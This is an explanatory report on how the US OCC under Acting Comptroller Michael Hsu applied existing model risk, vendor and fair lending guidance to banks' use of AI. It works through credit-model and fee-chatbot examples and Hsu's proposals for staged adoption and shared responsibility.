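# Michael Hsu and the application of existing bank supervisory guidance to AI

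## Who is Michael Hsu, and what guidance did US banks already have for AI?

Michael J. Hsu is an American bank regulator who headed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) from May 10, 2021 to February 10, 2025. The OCC charters and supervises national banks and federal savings associations. His tenure coincided with the release of ChatGPT and a surge of interest in generative AI, which produces text, images or other content on request. Under Hsu, the OCC held that older supervisory guidance on mathematical models and outside vendors already applied to banks' use of AI, as did fair lending law. The main document was guidance on model risk that the OCC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, issued together in April 2011. The OCC withdrew it in April 2026 through a bulletin titled *Model Risk Management* (2026).

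### The office and its reach

Hsu served only as Acting Comptroller, without Senate confirmation, but an acting head has the full powers of the office. Under the statute, reproduced on govinfo, the Treasury Secretary appoints up to four Deputy Comptrollers, and each holds the Comptroller's powers while the post is vacant. Secretary Janet Yellen designated Hsu under that provision, as the OCC announced in *Michael J. Hsu to Become Acting Comptroller of the Currency* (2021). He replaced Blake Paulson, who had been acting head since January 2021.

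Before taking the job, Hsu chaired the Federal Reserve committee that supervised the globally important banking companies operating in the United States, according to the OCC's biography, *Michael J. Hsu*. He had earlier worked at the International Monetary Fund, the Treasury and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Comptroller also sits on the board of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, and on the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where regulators watch for risks to the whole financial system. Hsu could therefore weigh in on AI outside his own agency, but he had direct authority only over the banks the OCC supervised.

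The OCC oversaw 1,109 banks with $14.5 trillion in assets in May 2022, almost 70 percent of the assets of all US commercial banks, according to *Statement of Kevin Greenfield* (2022), testimony by the OCC's deputy comptroller for operational risk policy to a House task force on AI. The great majority had less than $1 billion in assets, and only a little over 60 had more than $10 billion. Anything the OCC wrote about models had to work for both a global trading bank and a lender with a few branches and software bought from a vendor.

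### What guidance can compel

The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Reform* (2018) divides bank regulation into rulemaking, supervision and enforcement. A regulation binds banks much as a statute does, and an agency generally has to propose it in public and answer comments before it takes effect. Enforcement means legal action, such as a fine, against a bank that breaks the rules. In supervision, examiners routinely study how a bank runs itself and press it to fix weaknesses before they lead to losses or violations. OCC examiners plan this work around each bank's risks, and Greenfield described the review of new products and services as a key step in deciding what an examination should cover. A bank that starts using AI to approve loans would therefore expect examiners to ask about it.

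When examiners find a weakness, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential written demand that the bank correct it. The Federal Reserve, which also issues them, says the written record is important because examiners can use it to build a case for enforcement if the bank does not fix the problem.

Guidance informs all of this, but it is not law. It consists of bulletins, policy statements and answers to frequent questions in which an agency describes the practices it considers sound. Shortly before Hsu arrived, the OCC codified the limits of guidance in a regulation, *Role of Supervisory Guidance* (2021), which Paulson signed and which took effect on March 15, 2021. Under this rule, the OCC does not take enforcement action over a "violation" of guidance, and examiners may not issue a matter requiring attention for one. Their criticisms must identify a specific practice or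 condition that could weaken the bank, harm consumers or lead to a breach of law. Examiners may still cite guidance, including in writing, as an example of safe and sound conduct. The rule binds the OCC and was still in the federal regulations in August 2026.

Suppose an examiner finds a bank approving mortgages with a scoring model that no independent reviewer has ever tested. She can write that the bank may be misjudging its credit losses and that this threatens its soundness, and she can point to the 2011 guidance to show what adequate testing looks like. She cannot write that the bank has breached the guidance.

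Banks had wanted more protection, and industry petitioners asked the agencies to limit matters requiring attention to violations of law and demonstrably unsafe practices. The OCC declined because examiners try to catch deficient practices before they reach that point. It also declined to make guidance a safe harbor, so a bank that copies an example from a bulletin can still face criticism if the example does not suit its circumstances. On the other side, one critic of the rule thought the line between criticism based on guidance and criticism that merely refers to it would be difficult for "human beings to parse in practice". The OCC replied that bankers and examiners could understand it.

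The critic had a point about how these documents read. The OCC's bulletin carrying the 2011 guidance, *Sound Practices for Model Risk Management* (2011), said that national banks "should ensure" that their policies and practices were consistent with the guidance. A bank could lawfully do something else, but it would have to persuade its examiner, who worked from the guidance, that the alternative was sound.

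Examiners have less leverage today than they had in Hsu's time. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a joint rule that took effect on November 2, 2026. A practice now counts as unsafe or unsound only if it departs from generally accepted standards of prudent operation and either has caused or is likely to cause material harm to the bank's finances, or poses a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. The Miami Herald reported that examiners may issue matters requiring attention only for material financial risks and must handle other problems through nonbinding "observations". The OCC (2026) said the change puts such risks ahead of concerns about policies, process and documentation. Much of the 2011 guidance was about those things, so an examiner would now find it harder to press a bank to follow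 similar guidance.

### The 2011 guidance on models

The OCC issued the guidance as Bulletin 2011-12, and the Federal Reserve issued it as letter SR 11-7. The guidance replaced a 2000 OCC bulletin that dealt mainly with checking whether models worked. It still focused on that subject but also covered how banks build and use models and who is in charge of them. The FDIC adopted the text in 2017, with small changes, as its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

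The agencies defined a model as a "quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies "statistical, economic, financial, or mathematical theories ..." to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". Every such model has three components. The input component delivers data and assumptions, the processing component turns them into estimates, and the reporting component puts the estimates into a form managers can use. A credit-scoring model, for example, might take an applicant's income and payment history, use a formula to estimate the probability of default, and display a score on a loan officer's screen.

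Under the definition, a model's inputs may be partly or wholly expert judgment, so long as its output is quantitative. The agencies addressed methods outside the definition only in a footnote, which recommended that banks put them through a rigorous control process too. A machine-learning system that estimates the chance of fraud easily fits the definition, but it is much less clear whether a chatbot that answers customers in sentences does.

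Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model outputs. Outputs can be wrong because of flaws in the model's theory, data, assumptions or code. Even a sound model can be misused, for example if a bank builds it on borrowers in one market and applies it in another, or keeps using it after its customers' behavior has changed. Risk grows with a model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, how widely the bank uses it and how much depends on the results. The agencies also asked banks to look at their models together, since models that share data or assumptions can fail at the same time.

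The agencies' main remedy was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need incentives, competence and influence. An analyst whose bonus depends on launching a model has little reason to find fault with it, and even a capable, independent analyst can do little if managers ignore her. The agencies were wary of relying on a model's users for criticism, because users tend to question results that hurt them but not results that make their business look good. Users may also take good financial outcomes as proof that the model is sound.

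Validation organizes this challenge into a set of checks, made before and during use, that a model performs as the bank intends. People with no stake in the result should generally do these checks, or at least critically review any that the developers do themselves. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) applied the same expectation to models that a bank buys from vendors. If validators find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under tight constraints, until the deficiencies are fixed. After launch, the bank should review each model at least once a year.

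A full validation has three elements:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Validators examine the model's design, its documentation and the evidence for the method and variables its developers chose. They ask whether the data resemble the bank's actual customers or markets. They may also change the inputs slightly to see what happens: if a trivial change in income sends a borrower's estimated risk soaring, the model is probably unstable.
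- **Ongoing monitoring.** Staff check that data feeds remain accurate and that nobody has altered the code without approval. They compare the model's estimates with those of alternative models, a practice known as benchmarking. They also track overrides, the cases in which employees set the model's answer aside. Frequent overrides, or overrides that keep improving the results, often mean that the model needs rebuilding.
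- **Outcomes analysis.** Here validators compare estimates with what actually happened. One version is back-testing, which uses a period that the developers did not draw on when they built the model.

The agencies illustrated back-testing with value-at-risk, a standard measure of potential trading losses. Suppose a trading desk's model predicts that losses will exceed $10 million on only one day in a hundred. Over 250 trading days, two or three such losses would fit the forecast. If there were ten, validators would look for a missing factor or a faulty assumption. They would also investigate three in a single week, even if the year's total fit the forecast, because the agencies wanted banks to check whether these losses cluster.

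Sometimes a bank cannot run these tests, perhaps because a product is too new to have produced enough data. The agencies still allowed the model in that case, but asked the bank to tell senior managers about the gap and to compensate for it, for instance by limiting the model's use or by also relying on other information. This allowance was important for any new technique, and it left much to the judgment of the bank and its examiners.

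The board and senior management were responsible for the whole system. The bank was to keep an inventory of its models, and its internal auditors were to check that the controls worked. Documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates and what its limits are. That standard is hard to meet for a neural network, because its behavior comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

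How much of this a bank had to do depended on how much it relied on models and how badly a failure would hurt it. The FDIC did not expect the guidance to apply to banks with less than $1 billion in assets unless their use of models was significant, complex or unusually risky. The OCC addressed its bulletin to all national banks and set no such threshold, asking only that a bank's effort match its risks and the extent and complexity of its model use. Most of the OCC's banks had less than $1 billion in assets, and they had to settle with their examiners how much effort was enough.

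### Vendors, fair lending and Hsu's position

Banks get much of their AI from other companies, so guidance on third-party risk management also applies. The OCC's 2013 bulletin and the interagency guidance that replaced it in June 2023 covered how a bank should select a vendor, write the contract and monitor the vendor's work. The bank remains responsible for what the vendor does on its behalf, and the OCC can in some cases examine the vendor's services directly.

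Fair lending law has a firmer legal basis because Congress enacted it. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating against applicants on grounds such as race or sex, and requires them to give specific and accurate reasons when they turn someone down. These duties are the same whether a loan officer or an algorithm makes the decision.

Hsu treated this guidance as a working basis for AI. In *Tokenization and AI in Banking*, a speech to bank risk and compliance staff, Hsu (2023) said that the model risk and third-party guidance gave "additional clarity on supervisory expectations" wherever innovation involved algorithms or vendors. In *AI Tools, Weapons, and Accountability*, Hsu (2024) quoted the 2011 guidance on matching controls to a bank's risks and model use. But he thought the existing framework left some issues unresolved. In the same speech, he argued that the companies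 best able to correct an AI system's failures often bore little responsibility for them, and he doubted that contracts and lawsuits alone would change that.

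## How did the OCC apply its model risk guidance to AI?

The 2011 guidance does not mention AI. The OCC applied it to AI in August 2021, three months after Hsu took office, in a booklet on model risk for the *Comptroller's Handbook*, the manual its examiners use. The OCC announced the booklet to bank chief executives as well as examiners, and noted that the booklet applied to the supervision of community banks. Throughout the roughly 100 pages, the OCC reprinted passages of the 2011 guidance in boxes and surrounded them with its own newer advice, which contains all the references to AI.

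### From "some" AI to "many" AI tools

The OCC defined AI broadly, as "the application of computational tools to address tasks traditionally requiring human analysis". Its examples included fraud detection, credit underwriting, trading algorithms and chatbots. It wrote only that "some AI may meet the definition of a model", because a model has to produce quantitative estimates and AI does not always do so. It added that a bank's controls should match the risk of the function that an AI system supports, however the bank classifies the system.

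Under this rule, an AI system that helps decide who gets a mortgage needs strong controls even if the bank doesn't classify it as a model. Each bank decides for itself whether a tool is a model, and the OCC accepted that controls on other quantitative tools, such as a spreadsheet that applies fixed formulas, could be "significantly less robust". Without the rule, a bank might have saved itself work by declaring that an AI system was not a model.

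The OCC listed seven practices that sound management of AI risk typically includes:

- due diligence and risk assessments as the bank introduces AI
- enough qualified staff to run the AI and control its risks
- an inventory of the bank's uses of AI
- a risk level for each use
- clear limits on how the bank may use AI
- effective processes to validate that the results are "sound, fair, and unbiased"
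- technology controls, such as access restrictions, encryption, activity logs and checks on system changes

Most of these items would apply to any important software. The validation item is closest to the 2011 guidance but broader, since validation under that guidance mainly tested whether a model performed as the bank intended. A lending model can perform as intended and still treat some applicants unfairly.

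The OCC's booklet also addressed AI that keeps learning. The yearly reviews in the 2011 guidance, and its advice that material changes probably warrant new validation, suit a formula that a bank revises every two years. But a fraud detector that retrains itself every night may become a different model through a hundred small changes, none of which looks material on its own. The OCC suggested that bank policies cover how often to validate such systems, including their algorithms and parameters, but did not propose a schedule.

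Kevin Greenfield was firmer in his testimony to Congress in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT was released. "Many of the AI tools being employed would be considered models", he said, and the key principles of the 2011 guidance "apply to AI uses today". The change from "some" to "many" is probably partly due to a difference in scope. The booklet covered AI in general, whereas Greenfield was discussing tools that banks already used, and a good number of those, such as credit and fraud models, produced scores.

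Greenfield also told Congress that the booklet "does not create new guidance" and only educated examiners about practices in the existing text. That description is fair for most of the booklet but more debatable for explainability, a term the 2011 guidance does not use.

### Explainability as a part of validation

The OCC defined explainability as the extent to which bank personnel reasonably understand an AI system's decision processes and outcomes. It linked explainability to conceptual soundness, the part of validation that examines a model's design and theory. A validator can see how many points a traditional credit scorecard deducts for a missed payment and judge whether that number makes sense, but a neural network with millions of parameters has no comparable list of points to check. The OCC acknowledged that conceptual soundness may be difficult to evaluate for such models because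 their underlying theory and logic "may not be transparent".

Greenfield argued that if staff cannot explain how a system reaches its results, managers will struggle to judge the quality of its theory, design, data and testing. That leaves them little basis for credible challenge, the OCC's other name for the effective challenge at the center of the 2011 guidance. The bank may also be unable to confirm that the system suits its intended use. On this argument, explainability is necessary for checks already in the 2011 guidance, so the OCC could present it as nothing new.

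Even a model with an excellent record needs explaining, because the record may depend on conditions that will change. Greenfield pointed out that an AI system generally reflects the limitations of its training data. A bank that has lent only in good years, for example, has no data on bad ones. Comparing the model's forecasts with results would eventually reveal the problem, but only after the bank had made the loans.

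The level of explainability the OCC expected depended on how the bank used the model and how risky that use was. For significant decisions such as credit underwriting, the OCC wanted a "thorough understanding of how the model arrived at its conclusions". A system that picks which customers receive a brochure could presumably be less explainable. Where a model was hard to explain, examiners were to discuss how the bank had tried to understand it, what limitations the bank had found and what other controls it used to compensate. They were also to check whether the bank's internal risk ratings took explainability into account.

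The OCC did not ban opaque models, but banks had to do more work to defend them. The agency also did not specify how banks should explain a model or how good the explanation had to be, which left much to the individual examiner's judgment. Examiners could get help from the OCC's economists and other scientists, whose job, according to Greenfield, included assessing the strengths and limits of banks' models.

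### A credit model that misses its forecast

The guidance fits some AI well. Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to approve 10,000 personal loans. The model predicts that 4 percent of the borrowers, or 400 people, will default within a year, but 520 do. Because it estimates a probability from data, it clearly meets the 2011 definition of a model, and the bank should validate it in full. In outcomes analysis, which compares forecasts with results, the bank would first check whether chance could explain the extra 120 defaults.

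If each borrower has a 4 percent chance of defaulting, independently of the others, the standard error of the total is the square root of 10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96, or about 19.6. This measures how far the total typically strays from 400 by chance. The bank would see between 361 and 439 defaults about 95 percent of the time. The actual figure is about six standard errors above 400, and the odds of that happening by chance are far below one in a million.

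But defaults are not independent, because a recession or the closure of a large local employer can cause many borrowers to default together. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults were just 0.001, the standard error would rise to about 65, and the miss would be less than two standard errors instead of six. The bank should still investigate, but it could no longer be confident that the model was at fault.

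The OCC told examiners to check how a bank followed up a result like this. The cause might be a factor missing from the model, another error in its design, bad data, a change in the economy or in the bank's own practices, or chance. A benchmark can help the bank tell these causes apart. If the bank's old scorecard would have predicted 510 defaults on the same loans, the bank has reason to suspect the new model. If the scorecard would also have predicted about 400, something has probably changed in the economy or in the mix of applicants.

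The bank's next step depends on how it uses the model. In the booklet, the OCC distinguished predictive power, meaning the accuracy of the forecasts, from discriminatory power, meaning the ability to rank cases by risk. If every borrower turned out to be 1.3 times as risky as forecast, the ranking would still be right. The bank could keep using the model to decide which applicants are safest, but any interest rates and loss reserves based on the forecasts would be too low. As a stopgap, it could multiply each forecast by 1.3. The OCC calls such a correction an overlay and allows it if the bank justifies and documents it, but does not accept it as a reason to put off improving the model.

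If most of the extra defaults came from one group, such as people who applied through a new phone app, a uniform correction would overstate the risk of everyone else and still understate the risk of the app's users. Validators would check for this by breaking down the results by type of borrower. They would also change the model's inputs, one at a time and then several together, to see what drives its forecasts. Explainability helps here because without it the bank would know that its model failed but could only guess why.

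The OCC expected "early warning" measures to start soon after a model's launch, so the bank does not have to wait a full year to learn that something is wrong. An obvious measure would be whether missed payments rise in the first few months.

### A chatbot that answers questions about fees

Now suppose the same bank buys a chatbot that answers customers' questions about fees. The chatbot as a whole fits the 2011 definition of a model poorly. It is arguably a quantitative method, because it calculates which words are likely to come next. But the definition also depends on the output, and the bank uses the chatbot's sentences rather than the word probabilities. The number in "A domestic wire costs $25" is a statement of the bank's price, whether right or wrong, rather than an estimate. One component might still be a model, such as a feature that scores how likely a customer is to complain and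 transfers the call to an employee.

The chatbot is also difficult to validate, because the vendor may not disclose how it trained the system and no established theory explains why a given question will produce the right fee. The 2011 guidance addressed part of this problem. When a vendor withholds its code, a bank may have to rely more on sensitivity analysis, which tests how much the output changes when the inputs change, and on benchmarking. Staff could ask the chatbot the same question in twenty different ways to see if the answer changes, then compare its answers with those of experienced employees.

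Outcomes analysis is harder to adapt. A loan eventually defaults or gets repaid, but no later event settles whether a chatbot's answer was good. Reviewers can check answers to simple questions against the bank's fee schedule. The schedule is less useful when an answer is accurate but omits a waiver the customer could have claimed, so someone has to read the conversations and judge the answers. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen conversations and find no errors, the true error rate could still be around 1 percent, which would mean 1,000 wrong answers in a month with 100,000 conversations. If the vendor updates the software the following week, the review covers only the old version.

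The OCC had faced a similar problem with models used to detect money laundering. Nobody knows how much suspicious activity took place, so back-testing may be impossible. The OCC described an alternative in which the bank reviews the model's alerts and a sample of the activity it did not flag. Checking samples of a chatbot's answers would follow the same logic, but the task is less clear-cut because reviewers have to assess what an answer leaves out as well as whether it is true.

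Under the footnote in the 2011 guidance, a bank that decides its chatbot is not a model should still have a rigorous control process for it. Based on the seven practices, the bank might list the chatbot in its inventory, assign it a risk level and put a qualified employee in charge. It might also restrict the chatbot to questions about fees, have it pass everything else to staff, test its answers before launch and after each update, and keep logs. Buying the chatbot would not exempt the bank from this work. In the oral version of Greenfield's testimony, the OCC (2022) said that banks need controls for validation and explainability whether they build or buy an AI tool.

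The OCC's guidance is much less clear about how strict these controls should be. The OCC noted that risk may be higher when AI helps a bank comply with laws, protects customer information or performs critical operations. A bank could reasonably decide that a chatbot that answers questions about fees does none of these and rate it as low risk, even though thousands of customers use it. The booklet also gives no acceptable error rate for written answers, so the bank would have to choose one and defend it to its examiner.

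### Hsu's phases and gates

In his June 2023 speech, Hsu said that press reports of banks adopting generative AI were based more on speculation than on reality. That December, another OCC official told Congress that banks' use of it was "not widespread", according to Law360's *OCC Flags AI As 'Emerging' Risk In Banking System*.

Hsu advised banks to innovate in stages, starting with what they can control, expanding only when they are ready, and watching closely and adjusting as they go. He drew this from the OCC's 2017 guidance on new products before turning to the guidance on models and vendors. The order matters because the 2017 guidance covers any new activity, so a bank that could not decide whether its chatbot was a model would still need to do due diligence, get internal approval and monitor the results.

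In the same speech, Hsu said that developers train AI systems instead of programming them explicitly, so their outputs are unpredictable and they "may or may not do what we want". This complicates validation, which is supposed to confirm that a model works as intended, because that is hard to establish for a system that can respond in countless ways. Hsu did not conclude that banks needed different principles. In its December 2023 risk report, the OCC acknowledged that its guidance did not directly address AI but told banks to apply the same basic risk management, Law360 reported. Banks were to manage AI in a "safe, sound, and fair manner", according to the passage quoted in Fox Business' *Banking regulator warns financial firms about AI risks*.

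Hsu made the idea of stages more specific in June 2024, at a conference on AI and financial stability, drawing on the history of electronic trading. At first, computers gave human traders information, such as prices and forecasts. Later they guided the traders, helping them act faster and follow more complex strategies. Eventually algorithms bought and sold securities by themselves, following programmers' instructions. Each phase needed stronger controls than the one before. A trader can ignore a bad forecast, but automated trading has made flash crashes, in which prices plunge within minutes, much more likely.

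Hsu thought AI appeared to be following the same path, from a source of inputs to human decisions, to a "co-pilot" that enhances what people do, to an agent that carries out decisions on their behalf. He warned that the consequences of weak controls increase steeply along the way. He therefore proposed gates between phases, which a bank would open only after it had put proper controls in place and settled who was accountable.

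Hsu argued that banks should choose these stopping points in advance because competition makes it very hard to recognize when to slow down. His evidence came from derivatives trading, which grew faster between 2002 and 2005 than large dealers could process the paperwork, creating a backlog of unconfirmed trades. The dealers did not fix this partly because they feared losing business if they slowed transactions.

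The fee chatbot could pass through the same phases. At first, it might suggest answers to a call-center employee, who would look up the fee herself before replying. As a co-pilot, it would draft the reply for her to correct and send. As an agent, it would answer customers directly and refund fees without asking anyone. Corrections from the co-pilot phase would help the bank decide whether to move to the agent phase. Each correction is a kind of override, which the 2011 guidance already told banks to track. The bank might let the chatbot answer customers alone once employees have corrected fewer than one draft in 200 for three straight months, provided they are still reading the drafts carefully.

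Hsu called the phases conceptual and set no thresholds for the gates. He said banks might also consider whether a product deals directly with customers, a factor missing from the 2021 booklet's examples of higher-risk AI. To support different controls for different uses of AI, he quoted a line from the 2011 guidance on matching controls to a bank's risks and model use. The line had originally explained why a small bank could do less than a large one.

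The gates work best when a bank develops a system gradually and controls each step. A bank that buys a finished chatbot may offer it to customers on the first day, with no earlier phase to learn from. A routine update from the vendor might also let the chatbot issue refunds, so the bank would pass through a gate without having decided to.

Hsu's successor as Acting Comptroller, Rodney Hood, kept the same basic position. In April 2025 he said that banks should apply established model risk principles to AI tools, according to Mondaq's *OCC's Hood Emphasized AI Oversight and Inclusion in Financial Services*. A year later, the OCC (2026) replaced the 2011 guidance and withdrew the handbook booklet. The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI.

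## How did vendor guidance and fair lending law apply to AI?

A bank is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, even if it bought the chatbot from a vendor and never sees the training data or test results. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC restated this principle in June 2023 in joint guidance published in the Federal Register, *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* (2023). The same principle applies to fair lending law.

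### Buying AI under the 2023 guidance

The agencies described a vendor relationship as a cycle that runs from planning to termination. Before choosing a vendor, the bank does due diligence on the firm's finances, experience, security, legal compliance and ability to keep working through a disruption. An AI start-up may have a short history and may refuse to share what the bank asks for. For such cases, the agencies suggested that the bank record what it could not find out, work out what risk this creates, and compensate by getting information elsewhere, adding controls or considering another vendor.

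The next step is the contract, for which the agencies listed terms that banks typically consider, such as measures of performance, a right to audit the vendor, limits on what the vendor may do with customer data, notice of significant changes and a division of the costs if something goes wrong. In his 2022 testimony on AI, Greenfield added documentation of the models a vendor uses. For a fee chatbot, advance notice of every update would be useful, so that the bank could test the new version before customers used it.

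A small bank may not get that term from a large technology company. The agencies acknowledged this and advised a bank with little bargaining power to decide whether it could accept the remaining risk. If not, it could look for another vendor or do the work itself. Banks could also negotiate as a group, within the limits of antitrust law.

Once a vendor's service is running, the bank monitors it through performance reports, meetings, customer complaints and tests of the bank's own controls. The agencies wanted closer oversight where a vendor supported "critical activities", a term that could include any activity that significantly affects customers. Each bank decided which of its activities were critical.

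This scheme is harder to apply to AI because the vendor often relies on other suppliers. A company that sells a bank a chatbot may rent the underlying language model from a developer with which the bank has no contract. Commenters on a 2021 draft feared that banks would have to oversee every subcontractor. In the final text, the agencies asked banks to focus on how well the vendor oversees its own suppliers. This is more practical, but the bank may know only what the vendor tells it about the model.

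Some of the 82 comment letters on the draft suggested separate guidance on topics such as AI. The agencies wrote that they left particular technologies out of the text because its scope already "captures the full range of third-party relationships". They also declined to give small banks a safe harbor. One Federal Reserve governor publicly opposed the guidance, according to regreport.info's *Guidance for risk management in third-party relationships issued by agencies* (2023).

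The OCC can also examine a vendor's services under the Bank Service Company Act. Greenfield told Congress that this power could cover banking services supported by AI, depending on the facts. In 2023, the agencies added that they may take enforcement action over unsafe practices by a bank "or its third party". Because the examination power depends on the service performed for the bank, it is much easier to apply to a company that runs a bank's loan software than to the developer of a general-purpose model who is two contracts removed from the bank.

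### Who can fix a faulty chatbot?

Hsu helped issue the 2023 guidance. Ten days later, he asked in a speech who, "within a bank and among its AI vendors", should answer for an AI system's results. He said banks needed a clear answer as their AI projects grew. A system that learns moves away from its initial programming, which makes it easier for everyone involved to deny responsibility.

By June 2024 Hsu had a sharper objection, which was that with AI, the people who must answer for an outcome were no longer the ones most able to change it. He argued that accountability works best when it "aligns responsibility with capability".

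His example was a dispute with Air Canada. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travelers after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him to book a flight and claim a refund within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow retroactive refunds, and Air Canada refused to pay. When Moffatt brought a claim, the airline argued that it could not be liable for what a chatbot had told him. A tribunal in British Columbia ruled for Moffatt in 2024.

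Hsu agreed with the ruling but was more interested in the airline's reasoning. If a web page is wrong or an employee is incompetent, a company can find the fault and prevent it from happening again. With an opaque chatbot built on other companies' technology, most companies would struggle to work out whom to hold accountable or how to fix the problem. Hsu said Air Canada could do little to repair its chatbot compared with the company running the underlying language model.

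The case is weaker evidence for this than Hsu suggested. The chatbot may not have used a large language model, since Moffatt used it in November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the tribunal noted that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of the chatbot. Even if it did, the airline could have blocked questions about refunds or sent them to staff. A company that deploys AI can often limit the effects of an error that only the developer can fix, which is a reason to divide responsibility rather than move all of it to the developer.

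### Responsibility by layer

Hsu proposed a division of responsibility borrowed from cloud computing, where a "shared responsibility model" divides operations, maintenance and security between the customer and the provider depending on the service. A customer that rents only computing power has to secure the software it installs, while one that buys a finished application leaves most of that work to the provider.

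Hsu divided AI into infrastructure, model and application layers. He did not assign duties within them, but the fee chatbot shows how duties might be divided. The cloud company would be responsible for outages, and the developer for testing the model and warning customers about known weaknesses. Whoever built the application, whether vendor or bank, would be responsible for giving the chatbot the current fee schedule and keeping it from answering questions it cannot handle.

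It would still be hard to tell which company was responsible for some failures. If the chatbot has the right fee schedule but quotes last year's wire fee, the model may have ignored the document or the application may have retrieved the wrong page, and the two companies would have reason to blame each other. Hsu recognized that the framework needed agreement on the parts of each layer and on the types of vendor arrangement. He suggested that the US AI Safety Institute, then a new body within the government's standards agency, could do this with its consortium of more than 280 organizations.

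In theory, a bank could achieve the same result by contract, or by suing its AI supplier for negligence or under product liability law. Hsu doubted that this would change much beyond individual cases. He said that in the history of networks, platforms and utilities, private lawsuits alone had been unlikely to produce safe, competitive and fair outcomes. The guidance on bargaining power supports his doubt, since a bank that cannot get notice of an update is unlikely to get a promise to pay for the developer's mistakes. A dispute over a single airfare or bank fee is also too small to justify suing a technology company.

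Hsu listed three other ways to enforce shared responsibility:

- **A self-regulatory organization.** The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers, was his example.
- **A membership network.** Nacha sets the rules for electronic transfers between US bank accounts, and firms that want to use the network have to follow them.
- **Split reimbursement.** In Britain, when a fraudster tricks someone into sending a payment, the sending and receiving firms share the cost of repaying the victim.

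Split reimbursement comes closest to Hsu's principle because it gives each firm a financial reason to prevent the losses it can. But it requires legal force and a measurable loss, and the loss from a misleading chatbot answer is often hard to quantify. Hsu did not choose among the options. As Acting Comptroller, he had no power to impose such a scheme on AI developers, but he saw a role for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which could coordinate agencies and make recommendations to Congress.

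### Vendor guidance after Hsu

In its *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025), the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, agreed that the third-party guidance should apply to AI vendors but said that supervisors interpreted and applied it inconsistently. In May 2026 the association joined groups representing community banks and financial technology firms in recommending changes, published as *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026).

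On September 11, 2026, the three agencies and the credit union regulator proposed a replacement for the vendor guidance. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the proposal is shorter and drops the long lists of factors for contracts and monitoring. Banks would no longer need a full inventory of vendors, and examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. If a new vendor has little history or cannot share some information, the bank could decide that other factors make up for it. Banks would still be liable for what their vendors do when performing regulated banking activities.

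The proposal would also drop the category of critical activities. A relationship would count as "higher-risk" if its disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law or materially harm the bank's finances. A bank might rate a fee chatbot as critical under the 2023 guidance because it affects so many customers. Mildly misleading many customers would not make the chatbot higher-risk under the proposal unless the errors broke the law or became expensive.

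At the same time, regulators turned to core service providers, which many small banks depend on for the software that records accounts and transactions. The OCC had asked about banks' difficulties with them in its *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025). With the September proposal, regulators sought more supervisory oversight of these providers, which they said sometimes give banks little transparency, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*. That would put some pressure on the firms that control the technology, as Hsu wanted for AI, but it does not divide liability between them and the banks.

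The agencies later extended the comment period to December 16, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance still applied in early December because the agencies plan to rescind it only when the new text is final.

### Giving reasons for a refusal

When a lender uses a model to make credit decisions, those decisions are subject to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, not just supervisory guidance. The act prohibits lenders from discriminating on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised certain consumer rights. It applies to every stage of a credit transaction.

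A bank that refuses credit generally has to send the applicant an adverse action notice within 30 days. The notice either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant how to ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the reasons have to describe the factors the bank actually used, such as high card balances or a short credit history, and not just say that the applicant missed the bank's minimum score.

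The bank does not have to tell the applicant how or why each factor counted against her, so its legal duty is narrower than explainability, under which the OCC wanted banks to understand their models. Even this narrow duty can be difficult to meet with a complex model. Suppose a bank uses a model's output to refuse a woman who has recently changed jobs and moved, but the model would have supported approval if she had done only one of these. Neither factor alone is the reason, and software that ranks the factors may put either one first.

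In 2023, a bank chief executive told Hsu that his team had studied people whom the bank had turned down for a credit card under its standard method. The team found that an AI algorithm could identify a significant portion who were safe to lend to, but nobody could easily explain the algorithm's decisions. The executive recognized that this was a problem for adverse action notices. Hsu pointed to a circular in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal consumer finance regulator, said that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for adverse actions even when they use opaque models.

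The people the algorithm would approve need no such notice, and they would gain a card they could not otherwise get. Those it also rejects would want to know why, and Hsu asked how they could trust that the decision was fair when data can be biased and training can go wrong. He granted that wider access to credit was a compelling reason to use the algorithm, but left open whether that access could make up for "uncertain fairness".

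### Neutral variables and unequal results

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a lender's policy that looks neutral may be unlawful if it falls disproportionately on a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The lender can defend the policy by showing a legitimate business need, but the defense fails if less harmful means could reasonably meet that need equally well. For AI credit scoring, this meant documenting the model's purpose and comparing the model with alternatives that might discriminate less, according to Compliance Alliance's *Are the Algorithms Playing Fair?*, an article on CFPB guidance.

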